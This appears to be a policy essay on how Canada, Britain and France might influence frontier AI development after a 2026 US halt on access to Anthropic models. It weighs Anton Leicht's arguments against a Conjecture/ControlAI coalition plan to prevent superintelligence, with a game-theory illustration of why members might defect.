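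AISI had also tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, but it did so with Anthropic's consent and had no power to stop the launch. During the halt, Britain asked for an exemption and the Americans refused, according to DW's *US curbs Anthropic AI access, raising global concerns* (2026). Macron warned that France would not buy models that someone could switch off overnight. He also led G7 talks on supplying models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). Anthropic's account of the settlement mentions work with US officials and Amazon but no role for allied governments.

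### Carney's speech at Davos

Carney concluded from the halt that Canada must "build out and diversify", according to Fortune's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI* (2026). In a speech to the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, he had already described a "rupture" in relations with the United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, and called on middle powers to act together. Very little of the speech was about AI. He said these countries should not have to choose between "hegemons and hyper-scalers", meaning the great powers and the largest cloud companies, a line that Crawford, Van Oosterom and colleagues (2026) described as almost a throwaway.

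Canada's later agreements with Germany, its support for the Paris Call and its investment in Cohere are all consistent with the speech, though the speech may not have caused any of them. None of them commits the partners to bargain jointly with a developer or with the US government.

In June a policy adviser at the Ottawa meeting on the International AI Safety Report complained that the speech had led to little. BetaKit reported that Carney agreed at the G7 the same week that the United States could lead an AI coalition. Canada can look for other suppliers and still want American companies inside any safety agreement, so his position is less contradictory than it sounds. But his reported stance at the G7 suggests that he was not planning a coalition against those companies.

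The United States already led its own coalition, Pax Silica, which has 24 signatories and aims to secure supplies of minerals, chips, computing and models. The EU joined in late June, after initial opposition from France. Brookings concluded that middle powers that have not built their own framework still align with the United States by default, however little they trust it.

### Leicht's case against steering from abroad

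In the month of Carney's speech, Anton Leicht's *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* urged safety campaigners to stop using other countries to influence American developers. Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American research organisation. He argues that campaigners believe the worst risks arise during development, which happens in the United States and China, and so treat every middle power as a way to influence those two countries, whether through European law, a UN agreement or lobbying in London.

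Leicht thinks EU regulation does not work as a way to influence frontier developers. The EU has repeatedly delayed enforcing its AI Act, and he expects a developer that finds a rule too burdensome to ask the US administration for help. He doubts that the European code of practice achieved enough beyond California's law to justify the effort. He gives even less credit to a UN campaign for "red lines" on AI, which he suspects most powerful people in AI have never heard of.

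He also expects foreign pressure to become less effective. Europe's data protection law spread because officials settled the details before most politicians took an interest, and companies had adapted by the time anyone objected. Presidents are already interested in AI, and the US government watches for foreign rules that bind its companies.

Events since January partly support Leicht's theory. The White House intervened in September to put itself ahead of AISI, though British diplomacy restored the institute's access within weeks. The Seoul commitments of 2024, which he does not discuss, were a success, since several companies wrote safety frameworks to meet the deadline. But they fit his theory fairly well, because they called for a document that companies could write with little effort and came before Trump's return. The Commission's demands to OpenAI and Anthropic are harder to reconcile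 with his theory, because he called substantial future enforcement unrealistic and officials are now at least preparing for it.

Leicht also claims that trying to constrain the United States from outside does damage. American safety advocates, he writes, often have to deny that they want to import European rules, and loud talk of outside constraint has made treaties harder to get. He relies mostly on his own observation of politics, and names no American bill that failed because opponents tied it to Europe. California and New York both passed laws requiring safety frameworks, even though Britain and South Korea had done much to spread the use of such frameworks. But both states are Democratic, and the hostility that worries Leicht is strongest in the federal government.

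There is some sign of that hostility. In July Elbridge Colby, the US Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, dismissed cooperation among middle powers as "a distraction", according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *The Shortcomings of US Transactionalism*. He was speaking about alliances in general, so the remark shows how Washington would receive an AI coalition, but not that safety campaigners caused the hostility.

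Leicht's last objection concerns politics at home. A campaigner who asks Canada to spend its limited influence on a benefit for the whole world will lose the trust of ministers worried about Canadian jobs. He thinks European campaigners have already done this by hesitating to support new data centres in case they add another competitor to the race. He wants the same people to work on three national problems:

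- **Misuse:** Criminals may target rich countries whose governments are slow to build defences.
- **Lost income:** If AI replaces workers, wages and tax revenue could move to American companies that a middle power can't tax easily.
- **Conflict:** A country that falls behind suddenly may attack a neighbour, or use its place in the chip supply chain to stop AI development altogether.

Those who replied mostly object to the choice he offers. Oladimeji, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum from a Nigerian perspective, argues that the two kinds of work can't be separated, because an official who understands how models fail can protect Nigerians better and will also have more to offer in international talks. Oladimeji concedes that middle powers probably cannot stop the race, but thinks they can affect how badly it ends.

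AISI's work supports this reply. Its tests of Mythos Preview helped British organisations prepare for attacks, and its reports on safeguards led OpenAI to fix flaws that could have harmed people anywhere. British ministers could defend both as serving the national interest. Leicht's complaint applies better to campaign groups, which have to choose what to ask of a minister in a half-hour meeting. Even Leicht thinks middle powers might one day affect development if they first become strong in their own right.

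### A coalition strong enough to compel

Leicht praised one opposing plan, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, for its honesty but called it an impossible sell. The plan comes from Conjecture, a London AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign group. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than people at all intellectual tasks, as defined in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit.

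*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a companion paper to the plan, shares much of Leicht's pessimism. It argues that a middle power has little chance of winning the race and can't make a superpower stop by itself. It disagrees with him about the alternative of allying with a superpower, which it calls the "Vassal's Wager". The wager succeeds only if the superpower wins the race, keeps control of the winning system and avoids a major war. Even then, nothing would protect the weaker country if the superpower stopped respecting its independence. If the wager is that bad, a risky coalition may be worth trying.

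The coalition would work as follows:

1. **Adopt a system of checks.** Members ban dangerous AI research and accept inspections, for example under MIRI's draft treaty.
2. **Wait for enough members.** The agreement takes effect once signatories have at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population.
3. **Restrict trade.** Members control exports of AI hardware and software, and limit imports of AI services from countries outside.
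4. **Punish together.** If an outsider crosses a published red line, all members impose the same penalty, from targeted sanctions up to complete economic isolation.
5. **Reserve the right to self-defence.** In extreme cases, members may treat the research as an imminent threat equivalent to an armed attack.
6. **Split the superpowers.** As the coalition grows, either superpower could badly weaken the other by joining, so the last one outside gives in.

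The trigger's population requirement is hard to meet. Canada, Britain and France have about 8% of world output and 2% of its people. Adding the rest of the EU raises those shares to roughly 23% and 7%, which is enough output but only a third of the required population. Adding India would make up the shortfall. Without India, China or the United States, the coalition would need about five other very large countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria, Brazil and Bangladesh.

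India is unlikely to sign an agreement that restricts imports of AI services indefinitely. It built its summit around access to AI, and at the G7 in June its Prime Minister, Narendra Modi, called for "broad and inclusive" access to American models. His government also complained about losing Fable 5 for three weeks.

The trade restrictions would hurt the coalition's own members first. Clemens Fuest, a German economist cited by DW, put Europe's share of the world's AI infrastructure below 5%, compared with 75% for the United States. The coalition would therefore start by imposing a version of the June halt on itself. France also could not act alone, because the EU makes trade policy jointly and needs all 27 governments to agree to sanctions.

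Holding the coalition together looks like the weakest part of the plan. Penalties would work only if members kept them up while the United States retaliated, and it could retaliate against each member differently. Most of Canada's goods exports go to the United States. Britain relies on it for intelligence and for the missiles that carry its nuclear weapons. The plan spreads the cost of retaliation among members, but its first version doesn't address the possibility that the United States privately offers one government a deal to leave.

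The designers acknowledge that economic isolation may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach, because the prize would outweigh almost any temporary loss, and that "more extreme measures" might then be necessary. AISI's directors have since told Burnham that AI capable of improving itself has come much closer, so the milder stages of the plan may have to work quickly. A threat of force against a nuclear-armed ally would also be hard to believe.

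In June, ControlAI's founder was still making the case for a treaty in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026). MIRI has argued that an incomplete coalition can succeed if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing, which answers the objection that every country must join. This argument does not help Canada, Britain and France much, because other countries control most of those things.

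### Why a member might leave

A small example shows the difficulty. Suppose ten equal countries form a coalition, and make these assumptions, with the numbers chosen only for illustration:

- **Shared benefit:** Each member's restraint is worth 2 points to every country, including those that have left, because a safer model protects everyone.
- **Cost of staying:** American retaliation costs each member 6 points.
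- **Reward for leaving:** The United States gives a country that leaves a private deal worth 3 points.

If all ten members stay, each gets 10 × 2 − 6 = 14 points. If one leaves, it gets 9 × 2 + 3 = 21 points and the others each get 12. Every member has the same incentive to leave, but if they all do, there is no restraint and Washington has no reason to offer anyone a deal, so they all get nothing.

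| Assumption, with the other nine staying | Points for staying | Points for leaving |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 14 | 21 |
| Members also share something worth 8 points, which a country loses by leaving | 22 | 21 |
| The coalition achieves nothing unless all ten stay | 14 | 3 |
| Each member's restraint is worth 10 points to every country, not 2 | 94 | 93 |

The members could therefore discourage departures by sharing something valuable, such as a jointly owned model, or by fining a country that leaves. Members are also less likely to leave while the coalition is only just large enough to work, because any departure would end it. The 20% trigger has this advantage at the start, but loses it as more countries join and each one matters less.

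The last row shows why persuasion is so important to ControlAI. A government that expects superintelligence to end in catastrophe will value restraint very highly and may stay no matter what Washington offers, but one that joined for the sake of its technology companies probably won't.

Britain has already shown the temptation to deal separately, approaching Washington alone over both the June halt and AISI's access. *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything*, a summary of his views, suggests that Britain, South Korea and Japan may prefer deals with the United States to a joint project, so a coalition might have to start with Canada and part of Europe.

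### Specialising, aligning, pooling and hedging

Other strategies require less of a government, though most are meant to secure access to AI rather than to make its development safer. Chatham House sets out four such strategies for countries that want some independence, and each has a drawback.

A country can specialise in one part of the supply chain that others can't do without. The usual example is the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. Few countries can create such a company on purpose, and they may lose it to a foreign buyer. Chatham House treats Google's purchase of DeepMind as a warning for Britain and recommends powers to block such sales.

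A country can align with one superpower, as the United Arab Emirates did when it offered money and energy for American data centres and models. It gets good technology quickly but has little room to object if the superpower's priorities change. Britain's experience suggests that even a close ally needs precise terms. Leicht told 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that publishes interviews on global risks, that a British-American technology agreement ran into trouble when US negotiators brought food safety standards into the talks. OpenAI then pulled back from a linked data centre project, citing copyright rules and energy prices.

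Forethought, a research organisation, expects American companies to develop superintelligence but notes that the United States needs allies to beat China. It proposes that those allies stay aligned with Washington but attach conditions to their help. This is one of the few ways aligned countries can seek influence over how Washington uses its power. It works only if they set the conditions before they help and are prepared to withhold that help.

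Countries can also pool their resources. *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, argues that Canada and Britain each lack scale and should combine expertise, money and standards, especially in defence. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) favours small groups whose members trust each other and have different strengths. Such groups would be easier to hold together than Conjecture's coalition because their members would not have to confront Washington, but for the same reason they would put little pressure on it.

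The most expensive form of pooling would be a shared frontier model. Leicht estimates the cost at US$500 billion over four years, and expects each six-month delay to add about US$100 billion. US$125 billion a year is only about 0.35% of the combined output of the EU, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, South Korea and Japan, but he knows of no finance ministry that would pay its share. If these governments built the model, they would host one frontier developer themselves and could regulate it directly, but they would also add a competitor to the race that Conjecture and ControlAI want to stop.

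Hedging means buying from several countries and building at home only where independence is essential, as Japan does. It protects a ministry if one supplier disappears, but needs skilled staff to make the different systems work together. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) also puts adoption first, arguing that middle powers can lead in fitting frontier AI into their governments and economies, even if they never build it.

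### What the three countries have to bargain with

*The Future's Not Set*, by guywj, recounts that after the June halt the investor Judith Dada listed what a coalition might combine. Her list included Dutch chip-printing machines, Korean memory and Japanese equipment, which belong to other governments. For two of the three countries covered here, it included only Canadian energy and British talent and security expertise, which are more ordinary assets.

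| Asset | Canada | United Kingdom | France | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Market** | 41 million people | 69 million people | 68 million people, and a vote in an EU of 450 million | A developer can delay or withhold a model |
| **Skilled staff** | The three AI institutes and LawZero | AISI and the universities | Inria and graduates trained in French laboratories | Staff can leave, or already work for a developer |
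| **Data centres** | Land and energy | Demand from users, but costly power | Plentiful nuclear power | Companies can build elsewhere |
| **Procurement** | A growing defence budget | A large health service and central government | Defence and public services | Public bodies need good models too |
| **Google DeepMind** | None | Control over visas and employment law | None over its headquarters | Google runs Gemini from California |

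France is part of the largest market of the three, the EU's, but shares control of it with 26 other countries. Britain and Canada can make decisions faster but have smaller markets to offer developers.

Governments can use procurement more easily than they can pass a new law. A health service, for example, could refuse to buy any model whose developer had not given AISI two weeks to test it. But the developer could decline the contract and lose little revenue. DW put Anthropic's yearly revenue at nearly US$47 billion, so a £100 million contract would add about 0.3%. Several governments using the same clause would have more influence. No purchasing boycott appears to have followed Macron's warning in June.

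Leicht would prefer that countries bargain by offering data centres. Frontier developers don't have enough computing power to serve their customers, and he thinks a country that could supply a gigawatt of data-centre capacity within two years could ask for access to models on the same terms as American customers. The developer would then have a contract to protect and a reason to lobby Washington for an exemption. He told 80,000 Hours on 19 June that the halt was a "red herring" for this plan, because Americans had lost Fable 5 too. A week later, the US Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5, but to American organisations first. Leicht had treated restricted models of this kind as a separate case, and thought allies would need to meet shared security standards to get them.

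The bargain he describes would give a government access. The government could also ask for safety terms, such as a minimum testing period for AISI or a power to inspect how the developer monitors its agents at that site. It would have to ask before construction, while it still has leverage, although the company could still choose another site at that stage.

British ministers could disrupt work on Gemini for a time by making it hard for DeepMind to employ people in London. They could use this as a threat, but carrying it out would be unwise because Britain would lose the tax, teaching and advice of any researchers who moved away.

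The UK AISI's help with safeguards has influenced developers more clearly than any threat has. It works as long as a developer wants that help, but it gives the developer no reason to delay a profitable launch.

### What would change each side's mind

Leicht and the coalition's designers disagree mainly about what would happen if middle powers pushed harder, and less about how strong those countries are now. The EU may soon provide a test. If the Commission opens cases against OpenAI and Anthropic and makes them change how they contain their agents, and the US government allows it, Leicht would have to concede that foreign law can still affect development. If the Commission drops a sound case after a threat of tariffs, supporters of regulation would have to accept his point about retaliation. If the Commission loses over the Act's research exemption, neither side would learn much about American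 power.

Testing whether foreign campaigns hurt AI safety in the United States requires evidence from American politics. Researchers could show voters or congressional staff the same proposal with and without a European label and compare support. If the label reduced support substantially, especially among people who otherwise favour the rule, that would strengthen Leicht's case. If it made little difference, campaigners would have less reason to hide their foreign links.

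The next American restriction on access will test whether allies can act together. In June and September they mostly asked for help separately. If Canada, Britain and France agreed on a joint response and one of them turned down a better private offer, the coalition would look more plausible, though still far from imposing an embargo. If each made its own deal again, Conjecture and ControlAI would need a stronger answer to defection than spreading the cost.

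They also disagree about how much a country should risk to prevent superintelligence. The coalition's designers expect a race that could end in extinction or permanent domination by one state, so they can justify sacrifices that would otherwise be absurd. They acknowledge that the future becomes harder to predict if progress stalls before AI can automate its own research. A long stall would weaken the case for an embargo and strengthen the case for Leicht's work on jobs and defence. A serious loss of control over a frontier model would push governments the other way, as the much smaller accidents of July already have.
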